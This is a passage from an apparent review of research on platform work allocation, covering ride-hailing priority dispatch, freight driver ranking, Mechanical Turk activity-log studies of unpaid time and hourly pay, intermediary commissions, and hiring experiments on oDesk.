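Chen and colleagues used changes in rainfall and air quality in drivers' home towns to account for hidden differences between drivers. Poor farming conditions may push people to move to the city and drive full time, but should not affect which trips the software assigns them once they are there. With this method, the estimated gap was 9 CCY an hour, more than three times the ordinary estimate for the same sample.

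That result is hard to interpret, because correcting for ability should have made the gap smaller if better drivers tended to become favoured. The larger figure may hold only for migrants whose decisions depend on the weather at home, or those migrants may differ in some other way that affects pay. Two minutes' less waiting per hour is also too little to produce a gap that large. A gap of 6% to 8% is more believable, and dispatch probably explains most of it, since drivers can see in the app that higher scores bring higher priority.

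### Why a platform rewards one hour's work in another

Suppose 100 drivers want to work in the morning, but there are 50 jobs, each paying $10. If the platform assigns the jobs at random, each driver earns $5 on average. At night the platform needs 50 drivers. Half of the 100 would work then for $14, and the other half cannot work nights.

Without a priority rule, the platform has to pay $14 for each night job. If it promises night drivers first place in the morning queue, they are certain to get a $10 job instead of having an even chance of one. This raises their expected morning earnings by $5, so the platform can cut night pay to $9 and they still make $19 over the day. The platform saves $250 in total, while the 50 people who cannot work nights see their expected earnings fall from $5 each to nothing.

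The platform could probably cut night pay further, since a driver who refused the night job would now lose the morning job too. The scheme depends on there being times of day when drivers outnumber jobs and the platform cannot simply lower pay, for instance because of a legal minimum or a fixed split of the fare.

Chen and colleagues found signs in Platform X's records that the platform rewarded afternoon work with higher morning pay. Their model predicts that without priority in dispatch, driver shortages would be worst in the early afternoon. But drivers with priority had their largest pay advantage between 5 and 8 in the morning.

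In Buchholz (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, a discussion of the paper at the US Federal Trade Commission, the economist Nick Buchholz points out that priority and pay are interchangeable in the model. For each group of drivers,

hourly pay = (1 − *r*) × *s* × *R* / *N*,

where *r* is the platform's commission, *R* is total fares in that hour, *s* is the share of work that goes to the group and *N* is the number of drivers in it. Raising *s* by 8% has the same effect on pay as raising the drivers' cut, 1 − *r*, by 8%. Individually set pay could therefore produce the same gap openly, through prices.

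Buchholz suggests that a platform might use assignments instead of prices because assignments reveal less, can keep drivers busy when they might otherwise stop for the day, and let the platform send preferred drivers to the best riders. Nobody has tested these explanations. The first only partly fits Platform X, because its drivers could see the points formula, though not how much money a higher score would bring.

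Slides by Chen, Luo and Yuan for *Driving the Drivers* list Uber, DoorDash, Deliveroo and eight other companies as users of preferential assignment or of bonuses for completing many trips. The list does not separate the two, so it cannot show how common priority scores are.

### What would happen without the priority rule

Platform X kept its priority rule throughout the study, so Chen and colleagues simulated replacing it with random assignment among nearby drivers. In their model, riders book about 1.2% less driving time when fares rise by 1%. The model also assumes that drivers compare what they can earn in each hour with what that hour is worth to them elsewhere. Starting a shift is a burden, which explains why drivers tend to work in long blocks.

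The simulation ran twice, first with fares fixed and then with the platform choosing new ones. Drivers' "surplus" is the economic value they get from their day, counting both their earnings and the value of the time they spend on other things.

| Change after removing priority | Fares fixed | Platform resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | none | +7.79% |
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
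| Surplus of all drivers | +0.14% | +0.49% |
| Surplus of favoured drivers who keep their schedule | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Surplus of drivers who were never favoured | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Surplus of drivers who switch to a freer schedule | +3.51% | +3.81% |
| Share of drivers on a favoured schedule | −11.48 points | −9.98 points |

With fares fixed, fewer people drive in the afternoon, many bookings go unserved and revenue drops sharply. Higher fares bring some drivers back and put off some riders, which removes most of the platform's loss. The 7.79% rise in fares and the 3.51% gain in surplus appear together in the paper's abstract, but they come from different simulations, and the 3.51% applies only to people who change schedule.

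The effect on drivers' pay is larger than these surplus figures suggest. Chen and colleagues estimate that, when fares can adjust, the priority rule lowers average hourly pay by 7.26%, largely because it lets the platform keep fares down. Surplus changes less because it also counts the value of time away from the app. Favoured drivers' 8% advantage is measured against other drivers on the same app, so it is little guide to whether they earn more than they would without the rule.

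Removing priority in dispatch would still leave some drivers worse off. Migrants from other regions make up 69% of favoured drivers but 53% of the rest, and they tend to work long hours anyway. Women already on favoured schedules would probably lose too, while women on freer schedules would gain.

The directions of these effects are more trustworthy than their sizes, which depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model holds the platform's commission at 20%, so the platform cannot pay an afternoon bonus without charging riders more. By Buchholz's reasoning, a company that had to give up priority could recreate much of it through such bonuses, and fares might then rise by less than 7.79%. Drivers in the model also decide each morning whether to be favoured, although a real score takes thirty days to build, and the number of potential drivers is fixed, which rules out free entry.

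### Ranking freight drivers by their record

A Chinese freight platform appears to reward drivers for their past service, whereas Platform X rewarded them for being available. In *More Than a Match*, Chen and Sun (2025) analysed 34,802 delivery requests and 3,124 drivers in a city of about 10 million people over two weeks in August 2022. They mark the paper "very preliminary".

On this platform, a customer asks for goods to be moved and the platform sets the price. Nearby drivers see the request and can apply. If several do, an algorithm picks one. The customer then sees that driver's rating and experience and may cancel without penalty. On average, 2.5 drivers applied for each request. About 9% of matches were cancelled by the customer, and 12% of requests ended without a match.

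The company does not publish its rule for assigning requests, but Chen and Sun had the full list of applicants for each request and the winner. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the winner from drivers' ratings, punctuality, time on the platform and other attributes, then checked which of these contributed most to its predictions. Winners tended to have a high "behaviour score" from the platform, long experience, good ratings and many completed jobs.

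The prediction model approximates the dispatch rule but does not show which attributes the rule uses. Experienced drivers usually have many completed jobs and may also have better behaviour scores, so the model could give weight to all three attributes even if the real algorithm used only one.

Chen and Sun combined the attributes into a single priority score and split the drivers in half by score. High-score drivers earned 31.3 yuan an hour and low-score drivers 27.3, a gap of 15%. High-score drivers had also completed far more jobs, an average of 923 compared with 192.

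The causal evidence is weaker here than for Platform X. The earnings comparison accounts for the day and hour, but not for where drivers were or which jobs they applied for. A driver who has done 900 jobs has probably learned which requests are worth the trip. High-score drivers spent about 8% more of each hour driving, which explains only around half of the earnings gap. The rest comes from earning more per minute on the road, which could reflect a better choice of jobs. A better test would compare the later earnings of applicants who narrowly won or lost the same job.

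The study also leaves out some unpaid time, so real hourly pay may be lower than reported. Chen and Sun counted an hour as worked only if the driver carried out or applied for a job that overlapped with at least ten minutes of it. They did not count an hour a driver spent watching the app without applying for a job.

### Match quality against participation

The freight platform has a reason to favour experienced drivers. Customers accepted about 93% of high-score drivers and 88% of low-score ones, and the platform earns its commission only on completed jobs. But drivers who seldom win jobs may stop logging on.

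In Chen and Sun's model, a driver's expected hourly pay is

(1 − *r*) × *P* × *φ* × *λ*,

where *r* is the commission, *P* is the hourly price of delivery, *φ* is the chance of getting a job and *λ* is the chance that the customer accepts the driver. Priority raises *φ* for high-score drivers and lowers it for everyone else. The total number of matches is

*N* × (1 − e^(−*M*/(*γN*))),

where *N* is the number of requests, *M* is the number of drivers working and *γ* measures how badly drivers and requests miss each other. Priority does not appear in this second formula. It affects the number of matches only later, when drivers see their chances change and decide whether to work.

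In the simulation, replacing the current rule with random assignment among applicants cut the platform's commission revenue by about 3.5%. High-score drivers' surplus fell by 2.37%, while low-score drivers' surplus rose by around 2%. Customers were also worse off because more of them got a driver they didn't want.

Chen and Sun then varied the probability that a high-score driver wins a job when a low-score driver also applies for it. Commission revenue rose with this probability up to 0.65 and then fell. At 0.65, low-score drivers still win about a third of these contested jobs.

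The acceptance rates may explain why the peak is not higher. Moving a job from a low-score driver to a high-score one raises the chance that the customer accepts by 4.4 percentage points, but if no driver applies for a request, the job is lost. It therefore takes about twenty successful reassignments to make up for one request with no applicants, and more low scorers give up as the algorithm favours high scorers more strongly.

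The figure of 0.65 applies to one city and two weeks, and the model treats each driver's quality as permanent, although low-score drivers could improve if they got more jobs. Because the ranking appears to favour completed jobs and time on the platform, a newcomer who loses most contests also builds a record more slowly. The same problem kept worker B from ever practising transcription in the earlier assignment example.

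### Choosing trips or having them assigned

Besides choosing which workers are offered jobs first, platforms decide whether workers can turn jobs down, which affects how much paid time there is to share. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, studied a leading taxi operator in Singapore that offered each booking to several nearby drivers and let them decide whether to bid.

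Drivers often ignored ordinary trips while they waited for better ones, such as airport runs. This can make sense for one driver, who would otherwise lose the better trip to someone else. But when many drivers do it, ordinary bookings go unserved and drivers sit in empty taxis when they could be earning.

The researchers used location and trip data to build a model in which drivers think ahead about where each trip will leave them. They then simulated a system that assigns trips automatically. Average earnings rose even with the number of riders unchanged, because drivers spent less time without a passenger. In the longer run, more reliable service attracted more riders, and earnings rose again.

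The gains were uneven between booked trips and street hails. *Bidding or Allocation?*, an earlier account of the research by Miao, Chu and Zhang, gives a likely reason. Automatic assignment made bookings more attractive to drivers, so fewer looked for passengers on the street and more street riders went without a taxi.

This result is also a simulation, because the operator did not make the switch. A study of real changes found an effect in the same direction. In *Unintended Consequences of Algorithmic Management*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared ride-hailing drivers' records before and after moves to automatic matching. Drivers spent less time cruising and earned more, but became less responsive to sudden changes in demand.

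These effects continued after drivers left automatic matching. The drivers may have picked up better habits while using it. Those who joined may also have already been changing how they worked, in which case the matching system caused less of the change.

Higher average earnings can coexist with a flexibility penalty, because an automatic system may create more paid time overall but use a priority score that gives most of it to certain drivers. Automatic assignment also ignores information that drivers have and the software may lack, such as whether they are tired, feel unsafe in an area or need to be home soon. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms compensate drivers for the loss of control, but their main results concern earnings, not stress.

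### How workers learn to use recommendations

In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) studied a retail delivery company in New York that lets workers choose which customers' orders to shop for and deliver. The data cover about 1.2 million orders and 5,292 workers between November 2022 and October 2023. Workers can browse every order in their area, and a separate tab shows the ones the software recommends for them.

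The software also combines some orders into bundles of two, which a worker must accept or decline together. About 60% of orders were in such bundles. Workers could also make their own bundles by accepting several orders at once.

The researchers compared each order a worker took with everything else on offer in the previous hour. Among workers who went on to complete at least 129 orders, a recommendation clearly made an order more likely to be chosen during their first 53 orders, but had no detectable effect after that. New workers' punctuality kept improving until about their 350th order. Successful workers seem to use recommendations while learning the job and then rely on their own judgement.

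The study measured on-time deliveries and items picked per hour, not hourly earnings. Sinchaisri and Jiang's slides on the same data, also titled *Learning on the Go*, show that recommended orders paid more. But those orders also contained more items and were more often bundled, so they may not have paid more per hour.

Sinchaisri and Jiang also suggest that slow starters improved if they bundled moderately early on, while people who took on too many orders at once did badly later. The evidence for this is thin. The percentages in the slides fit groups of 27 workers, which would mean only one person moved from the slowest group to the fastest. The analysis also includes almost none of the workers who left quickly, although about 40% of the 1,131 newcomers completed 12 orders or fewer.

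### Which mechanisms could apply to micro-tasks

Giving some people first access to scarce work would probably matter at least as much online as it does for drivers. Platform X's favoured drivers waited about two minutes less per hour in a market where everyone got regular trips. On an AI-training platform where tasks run out, workers with priority might work all day while the rest earn nothing. Prolific, by contrast, says it aims to spread studies evenly.

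Crowdsourcing platforms are less likely than taxi companies to reward work at unpopular hours. A taxi company needs drivers in one city at three in the afternoon, whereas a labelling platform can send a task to someone in another time zone. Crowdsourcing platforms do have a reason to reward those hours when tasks require a particular country, language or profession, or when a client needs answers within minutes.

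A closer parallel to the freight platform's ranking is Mechanical Turk's approval-rate filters, which also favoured workers with long, clean records and made it harder for newcomers to build one. But a micro-task platform may have less reason to worry about discouraging low-ranked workers. In Chen and Sun's matching formula, with *γ* set to 1 and one worker per task, about 63 of every 100 tasks are matched with a worker. If a fifth of the workers leave, that drops to 55. With five workers per task, the same loss lowers the number only from 99 to 98.

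A platform with a large surplus of workers could therefore give high-ranked workers far more priority than was best for the freight platform, without losing much itself. Low-ranked workers would have more unpaid time. The platform would have more reason to limit priority for rare languages and specialist skills, where each departure leaves tasks undone.

Automatic assignment could help micro-task workers by cutting the time they spend searching for tasks. But unlike taxi drivers, who normally get paid for a completed trip, micro-task workers risk having finished work rejected without pay. Experienced workers avoid requesters who reject often, and they would lose this protection, one of their main ones, if they had to accept whatever the software sent them.

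## Worker activity logs: hourly pay once unpaid time is counted

Micro-task platforms have rarely shared records with outsiders as complete as those from ride-hailing and freight, so researchers have asked workers to install browser plug-ins that log their activity. The two main studies cover Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, and so describe only an open task list with eligibility filters. They still provide the best measurements of effective hourly pay in micro-work, meaning pay divided by all the hours a worker spends on the platform.

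### What the plug-in recorded

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the largest log study of the platform. Its data came from Crowd Workers, a Chrome plug-in that showed users how much tasks paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people who had chosen to install it.

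For each task, the plug-in recorded the reward, the requester, when the worker accepted it, and when they submitted it or returned it (gave it back unfinished, for no pay). The plug-in also collected approvals and rejections from workers' account pages, but for only about 30% of tasks.

The activity logs did not record keystrokes or mouse movements, so the researchers could not tell whether someone was working or had left the desk. To limit the resulting errors, they dropped the fastest and slowest 5% of submitted tasks.

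Most workers in the data were light users. The median worker logged about 129 tasks and six hours of work, while one completed more than 107,000 tasks.

### From timestamps to an hourly rate

The simplest method divides a worker's total rewards by the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or returning them. By this method, the median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and 111 workers, or 4%, averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

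The method overstates working time when tasks overlap. On an open list, workers often accept several tasks at once so that nobody else can take them. Suppose someone accepts three tasks at noon, each paying $0.25, and does them one after another in five minutes each. The recorded times, all counted from noon, are 5, 10 and 15 minutes, which add up to half an hour and give a rate of $1.50 an hour. The worker spent 15 minutes and earned $3.00 an hour.

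Hara and colleagues therefore also merged overlapping tasks into single blocks of time. In a third version, they joined blocks less than a minute apart, to include the short gaps when workers look for the next task or wait for a page to load.

| How the researchers counted time | Median worker, per hour | Mean worker, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the time for every task | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| Count overlapping time once | $2.11 | $3.48 |
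| Count overlapping time once and include gaps under a minute | $1.99 | $3.32 |

Median hourly pay is close to $2 under all three methods. Workers earned $95.96 each on average, and their combined earnings divided by the 103,030 hours counted under the third method come to about $2.50 an hour, so light users do not explain the low median.

Workers who logged few tasks make the 4% figure less reliable. Half of the 111 workers who earned more than the minimum wage had logged 12 tasks or fewer, so some of them may just have found a few well-paid tasks.

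### Searching, returned tasks and rejections

In Hara and colleagues' data, including short gaps lowers the median worker's pay from $2.11 to $1.99 an hour, or about 6%. Searching for work must lower pay by more than this, because the count entirely excludes searches longer than a minute. They also write that ignoring unpaid work would raise median pay from $1.77 to $3.18 an hour, but these figures are not comparable because $1.77 is the rate for the median worker and $3.18 is the rate for the median block of work.

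Workers returned 12.8% of tasks, and these took up 45,778 recorded hours, nearly a third of all recorded task time. Workers probably lost less time to returned tasks than this total suggests. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds but the mean was over six minutes, so a minority of very long ones account for most of the hours. Some workers may have reserved those tasks and never started them, and the researchers removed extreme times only for submitted tasks.

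Leaving out tasks that paid nothing, nearly all of which workers had returned, raises the rate for the median task from $2.54 to $3.31 an hour. The plug-in did not record why workers returned tasks. They might have met unclear instructions or a broken page, or found the work slower than they expected.

Among tasks with a known outcome, requesters rejected 0.6%, far fewer than the one in ten in the earlier worked example. Workers may still have lost time to rejection indirectly, since they had reason to return a doubtful task rather than risk their approval rate.

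### Why the average requester paid $11.58 an hour

In the same data, the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, while the median worker earned about $2. These figures can differ this much because the requester average gives each requester equal weight, regardless of how many tasks they posted. One requester had 405,709 tasks in the log, while 3,667 had a single task each.

Suppose nine requesters each need one hour of work and pay $12 for it, while a tenth needs 91 hours and pays $2 an hour. The average requester pays $11 an hour. But workers earn $290 for 100 hours of work, or $2.90 an hour, because they spend most of their time on the tenth requester's tasks.

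A few requesters with very high rates also widen the gap by pulling up the average; the median requester paid only $4.57. The gap widens further because the requester figures leave out returned tasks and unpaid qualification tests, which lower workers' hourly pay.

About a quarter of requesters paid more than the minimum wage, but most of those had fewer than ten tasks in the log. The best-paid kinds of work were also less common. Hara and colleagues found about 314,000 data transcription tasks, with a median rate of $1.24 an hour, and about 50,000 video evaluation tasks, with a median of $10.30.

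The tasks a worker gets can therefore greatly affect their pay. A recommender that moved one person from transcription to video evaluation could multiply their earnings, but it could not do this for everyone, because there were six times as many transcription tasks as video evaluation tasks.

Tasks that required some qualification paid a median of $2.63 an hour, against $2.45 for those that did not. Where requesters screened workers by approval rate, the median was $2.30, lower than for tasks with no qualification. Where they required a minimum number of approved tasks, it was $4.14. Workers with a long record of approved work therefore had access to some better-paid tasks, although those tasks may also have been harder.

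### Where the unpaid time goes

*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) measured unpaid time in more detail. The researchers paid 100 Mechanical Turk workers $10 each to use a new plug-in for a week, during which the workers completed 40,903 tasks. Forty-one of the workers lived in the United States and 45 in India.

The plug-in detected which Mechanical Turk page a worker had open and whether the worker was moving the mouse, scrolling, clicking or typing. This let it separate time on tasks from time on the search page, a requester's profile or the worker's own account page. Every 30 seconds, it checked the list of tasks the worker had accepted, which helped it track workers doing several tasks at once.

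The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and another 33 minutes on unpaid activities, so a third of the time brought in nothing. Counting the unpaid time lowered median pay from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. Toxtli and colleagues sorted the unpaid activities into four categories:

| Category | What workers were doing | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Working on tasks that ran out of time, checking their account page and earnings | 13 | 14 |
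| "Hypervigilance" | Searching, watching requesters' profiles, managing accepted tasks, checking qualifications | 11 | 28 |
| "Lack of guidance" | Starting tasks and returning them, previewing tasks, messaging requesters | 6 | 16 |
| Logistics | Logging in | 1 | 1 |

Payments rank first by median time, but hypervigilance (watching for work) ranks first by mean time because a few workers spent far longer on it than others. These workers opened several requesters' profiles and went through them in turn, apparently to check for new tasks.

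The race for tasks also wasted time when workers ran out of time on tasks they had accepted. This happened to 37% of workers, and those who lost the most time had usually accepted many tasks at once. They were probably reserving the work before anyone else could take it, and then could not finish it all in time.

On these figures, if a better allocation algorithm had cut search time by removing all 11 minutes of hypervigilance from a typical 100-minute day, and changed nothing else, hourly pay would have risen by about 12%. Workers who spent hours watching for tasks would have gained more. Fewer tasks might also have timed out if workers hadn't needed to reserve them.

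The study included only 21 workers with Amazon's Masters qualification. The median Master spent 24 minutes a day on unpaid activities, compared with 43 minutes for other workers. Masters also spent more time on paid tasks and earned $13.80 a day, compared with $5.50 for other workers. Their access to extra tasks may have made searching quicker, but Amazon had selected them partly for their records, so they might have done better anyway.

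Unpaid time also differed by country, though the numbers of workers were small. Workers in the United States spent 23% of their working time on unpaid activities and workers in India spent 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The five workers in Brazil spent 81%.

Toxtli and colleagues estimated unpaid time conservatively. They left out breaks and time spent reading instructions, because researchers disagree about whether these count as paid work.

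The dollar figures are less certain than the finding that unpaid time is substantial. The median worker earned $8.07 a day. Over 67 minutes of paid work, that would be about $7.20 an hour, nearly twice the reported $3.76. Dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give the median hourly rate, but a difference this large raises doubts about the exact hourly rates.

Workers tended to overestimate their unpaid time. Their median guess was two hours a day, and 63% felt they spent too much time on it. If workers report their earnings accurately, researchers who rely on workers' memories of unpaid time could therefore underestimate effective hourly pay.

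### What intermediaries take

On some platforms, workers receive less than the requester offers because another company keeps part of the payment. Xie, Maddalena and colleagues (2023), in *The Dark Side of Recruitment in Crowdsourcing*, studied this on Figure Eight, a micro-task platform formerly called CrowdFlower and now part of Appen. Figure Eight recruited workers partly through outside websites, which it called channels. Many were rewards sites where people also earned money by clicking on advertisements, shopping or watching videos.

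The researchers posted a survey that paid $0.50 and collected answers from 60 workers on each of the five most popular channels. They expected the survey to take three minutes, so the intended rate was $10 an hour. They asked workers how much they would receive and compared the answers with Figure Eight's payment records.

| Channel | Worker received | Share of the $0.50 | Hourly rate at three minutes per survey |
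|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (Figure Eight's own) | $0.50 | 100% | $10.00 |
| NeoBux | $0.37 | 74% | $7.40 |
| Clixsense | $0.35 | 70% | $7.00 |
| InstaGC | $0.27 | 54% | $5.40 |
| Swagbucks | $0.20 | 40% | $4.00 |

Figure Eight also charged the researchers a 20% fee on top of the reward, so each survey cost them $0.60. A Swagbucks worker received a third of that.

Requesters could not easily allow for these commissions because Figure Eight included every channel by default and revealed the commissions only after a job was complete. Xie and colleagues also examined records of 53,065 tasks from 2015 to 2018, together with commission data up to 2019, and found that the commissions changed over time and took a larger share of small rewards. Overall, workers on the outside channels lost about 20% to 60% of what requesters had paid.

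Workers could also wait longer for their money. Clixsense paid standard members only once they had earned $8, and Swagbucks let people exchange their points at the end of the month.

The channels brought tasks to people who might not have found Figure Eight themselves. Some NeoBux and Swagbucks workers reported that the channel gave them a task and didn't let them choose another. Those channels both took a cut and decided who got the work. Elite took no commission, but its workers had to answer at least 100 unpaid test questions correctly before they could start earning.

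Figure Eight's commissions show why a requester's budget is a poor guide to a worker's pay, but they are not evidence of the margins that AI-training companies take today.

### Comparisons with ordinary jobs

Cantarella and Strozzi (2021), in *Workers in the crowd*, tested whether people who do micro-tasks earn little because they would earn little in any job. They compared them with similar people in ordinary jobs, using surveys rather than activity logs. The International Labour Organization had surveyed micro-task workers on five platforms in 2015 and 2017, and they matched the answers of 1,393 people in the United States and 1,000 in Europe with general surveys of working conditions.

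The estimate compared the hourly pay of micro-task workers with that of other workers of the same age, sex, education, health, household circumstances and previous occupation. The hours included unpaid time, which micro-task workers spent searching and qualifying for tasks and other workers spent commuting.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay in ordinary jobs | $30.77 | $17.06 |
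| Average hourly pay in micro-tasks | $7.21 | $6.59 |
| Average hourly pay in ordinary jobs, unpaid time counted | $26.95 | $15.45 |
| Average hourly pay in micro-tasks, unpaid time counted | $5.37 | $4.69 |
| Gap between similar workers | 61% | 71% |
| Gap between similar workers, unpaid time counted | 68% | 75% |

Commuting narrows the gap a little, but micro-task workers lose a larger share of their time. They reported spending about a quarter of their platform hours on unpaid activities, somewhat less than the third that Toxtli and colleagues logged.

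Education and experience explain little of the difference. People with degrees earned about the same as everyone else on micro-task platforms, although they earn more in ordinary jobs. This result probably does not apply to AI-training platforms, which advertise much higher rates for lawyers and doctors.

People who look similar in survey data may still differ in ways the surveys don't measure, such as how fast they work. To account for this, Cantarella and Strozzi used the fact that people with full-time caring duties are more likely to take up micro-tasks. Comparing carers with others removes these hidden differences if caring affects hourly pay only by making people more likely to work on the platforms. With this method, the estimated gap was 57% for the two regions combined, or 63% with unpaid time counted.

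That assumption is questionable, because someone looking after a child may work more slowly and so earn less per hour. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from about 17% to 78%. The estimate supports the conclusion that micro-tasks pay less than ordinary jobs, but it cannot show how much hidden differences between workers matter.

Micro-task workers were also much more likely to want more work, though not necessarily on the platform. The difference was 60 percentage points in the United States and 25 in Europe after accounting for workers' characteristics. This fits a market with so few tasks that a faster matching system would soon run out of them. It also means that many of these workers may not have had the option of an ordinary job with the same hours.

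### What the logs miss

Both log studies relied on volunteers. Hara and colleagues suggest that highly experienced workers may have had little interest in the plug-in, in which case typical pay was higher than the study found. Toxtli and colleagues recruited partly from people who had joined their earlier studies. Other workers may avoid such tools because of what they would learn. One worker in *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), a study of software that lets workers monitor platforms, said, "I feel like I'd get depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do".

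The plug-ins may also have changed the behaviour they recorded. Crowd Workers displayed hourly rates, which could help people choose better tasks, and Toxtli and colleagues asked participants to look at daily graphs of their own time. In *TurkScanner* (2019), Saito and colleagues went further and logged working times to predict a task's hourly pay before a worker accepted it.

Neither log study randomized which tasks workers saw, so the logs show who earned more but cannot separate the effect of allocation from that of skill, experience or having more free time. An experiment that gives only some workers advice on choosing tasks can separate these effects.

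The plug-ins also recorded little of what workers did on other sites. If someone did a paid study on Prolific during a quiet half-hour on Mechanical Turk, the log would omit both the work and the income. It would also omit most of the time workers spent on forums learning which requesters to trust. The data predate the widespread use of chatbots.

No comparable log study of Prolific or an AI-training platform appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026. The closest is *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), which studies how people's working hours respond to pay. Under an agreement, Prolific provided weekly averages of hours, hourly pay and completed tasks across all active participants. The study's data also included each survey respondent's registration date and lifetime number of approved submissions.

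A platform's own figures don't rely on volunteers, but averages hide the difference between workers who get studies every day and those who get almost none. If Prolific counts only time spent in studies, its hourly figure also leaves out the time workers spend watching the dashboard.

Researchers do not have even a published average of this kind for AI-training platforms. They could collect their own data with Toxtli and colleagues' plug-in, which was designed so that others could adapt it to a new site, mainly by specifying which pages count as paid work.

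## Experiments on recommendations, worker guidance and algorithmic assignment

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose which workers get, for example, a recommendation. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a large enough difference in their later work or pay can be attributed to the recommendation. Researchers have run such experiments on who gets hired, how novices choose tasks and how people react when they learn that software assigned their work, but few of these experiments measured hourly pay.

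### Recommending workers to employers

*Computer-Mediated Matchmaking* (Horton, 2012) describes an experiment that began in June 2011, when the freelance marketplace oDesk, a forerunner of Upwork, started suggesting workers to some of its new employers. After posting a job, these employers saw a pop-up window with about six candidates and could invite any of them to apply. Software chose the candidates for their relevant skills, availability and ability, which it calculated from skill tests, feedback ratings and past earnings. Employers in the control group saw no suggestions, but both groups could search for workers as usual.

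*The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (Horton, 2017) reports that the recommendations raised the fill rate for technical jobs, such as programming, by 20%. The 2012 draft put the increase at 17% and found no effect on non-technical jobs.

Horton found no sign that the recommended workers took jobs from others. In the draft, employers who saw recommendations also hired more unprompted applicants, apparently because they looked through those applications more carefully. Much of this hiring was probably for extra work, since only 15% of oDesk employers in a survey said they would have hired locally without the site.

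The result for non-technical jobs is the better guide to micro-tasks, because recommendations helped most where few people were likely to apply, and a simple labelling batch on an open list rarely lacks workers. If every task will find a worker anyway, a recommendation can only change who gets it. Newcomers would probably get fewer tasks, because oDesk's ability score included past earnings.

A ranking can also reduce total work. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers on a large job platform. Advertisements moved workers who paid for premium membership to the top of the search results. Employers gave these workers more attention, but overall hiring fell by 0.9%.

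Better recommendations might weaken workers' bargaining position too. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that freelancers charge well above their costs even though job seekers far outnumber jobs. They attribute this partly to employers' difficulty in searching for workers, which limits direct competition. Software that makes candidates easy to compare could reduce that advantage. Micro-task workers have less of this advantage to lose, because many people can do the same task and the requester usually sets the price.

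### The barrier facing new workers

An employer who tries out an unknown worker has to explain the job and check the results. If the worker turns out to be good and gets a public rating, much of the benefit goes to the worker and to later employers. Each employer therefore has a reason to let someone else hire newcomers first.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) tested how being hired affects data-entry workers. In 2010, Pallais invited low-wage workers on oDesk to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random. The other 2,815 formed the control group.

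Everyone Pallais hired received a public rating from one to five, based on their measured performance. Half also got a short, uninformative comment of the kind common on the site. The other half got a detailed comment on speed, accuracy and punctuality if their rating was at least four.

Over the next two months, getting one of these jobs roughly tripled inexperienced workers' earnings on the site. These workers were also more likely to find work and asked for higher wages. Their earnings were low to begin with, since most of the people Pallais invited had never had a job on oDesk. Detailed comments raised earnings further on average, but they helped workers who had done well and hurt those who had done badly.

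The public rating seems to have mattered more than the work experience. Workers did no better while other employers could see only that someone had hired them, but their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared.

Pallais also tested whether the newly rated workers had simply taken jobs from others, by comparing oDesk's 74 job categories. Employment rose and average wages fell in the categories most affected by the experiment, relative to the rest. The experiment therefore seems to have created extra work, but some established workers may have had to accept lower pay. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between individual workers, because Pallais did not randomise which categories were affected.

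Ho and Vaughan's assignment algorithm makes a similar investment by using the first workers who arrive to learn who is good at what. AI-training platforms often shift this investment to newcomers by giving them unpaid tests. Passing may help a worker little elsewhere, since Mercor, for example, does not give out assessment scores. Pallais's recruits, by contrast, were paid for their trial, and every employer on the site could see the result.

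### Teaching novices to choose tasks

On an open list, workers may be able to raise their pay by choosing better tasks. Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, surveyed experienced workers on Mechanical Turk who earned more than the US minimum wage. From 68 usable responses, they extracted a short rule that many of these workers shared:

1. Accept tasks from requesters who pay more than $8.29 an hour according to TurkerView, a tool that pools workers' data on requesters.
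2. If TurkerView has no figure, accept tasks from requesters who score above 3.69 out of 5 for fairness on Turkopticon's rating tool.
3. If neither tool has data, accept tasks that pay more than $0.23.

In October 2018 the researchers recruited 100 novices, each with fewer than 500 completed tasks, and randomly assigned half of them to follow the rule. Everyone first worked as usual for six days while a plug-in logged their activity. Over the next six days, those assigned to the rule received a $0.10 bonus for each completed task that fitted it. The hourly rates below exclude these bonuses.

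| Hourly pay | First six days | Next six days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule followers, median | $2.16 | $1.93 |
| Rule followers, mean | $1.95 | $2.20 |
| Control group, median | $1.55 | $1.19 |
| Control group, mean | $3.00 | $1.17 |

The change in pay differed significantly between the two groups, mainly because pay fell in the control group. Rule followers' pay did not change detectably, though their median fell. Savage and colleagues suggest that tasks were scarcer in the second period and that the rule protected the workers who used it.

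The experiment is too small and too selective to establish this. Fifty-one of the 100 novices removed the plug-in before the second period. The researchers then excluded seven people in the control group who already followed the rule and 12 in the treated group who never followed it. They report analysing 21 treated workers and 11 controls, but their counts leave only 19 treated workers.

These exclusions undo much of the benefit of randomisation. Some people may have ignored the rule because they lacked the qualifications for better tasks, so those who remained in the treated group may have had access to better work from the start. In a control group of 11, one or two people with an unusually good first week could also account for much of the fall in the mean.

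In the data on individual tasks, those that fitted the rule paid a median of $7.04 an hour, compared with $3.27 for other tasks, but the median time to find one was 61 seconds instead of nine. With search time included, the rates were $4.12 and $2.13. Being selective therefore seems to raise hourly earnings despite the longer searches, at least when few other workers are using the same rule.

### If everyone followed the rule

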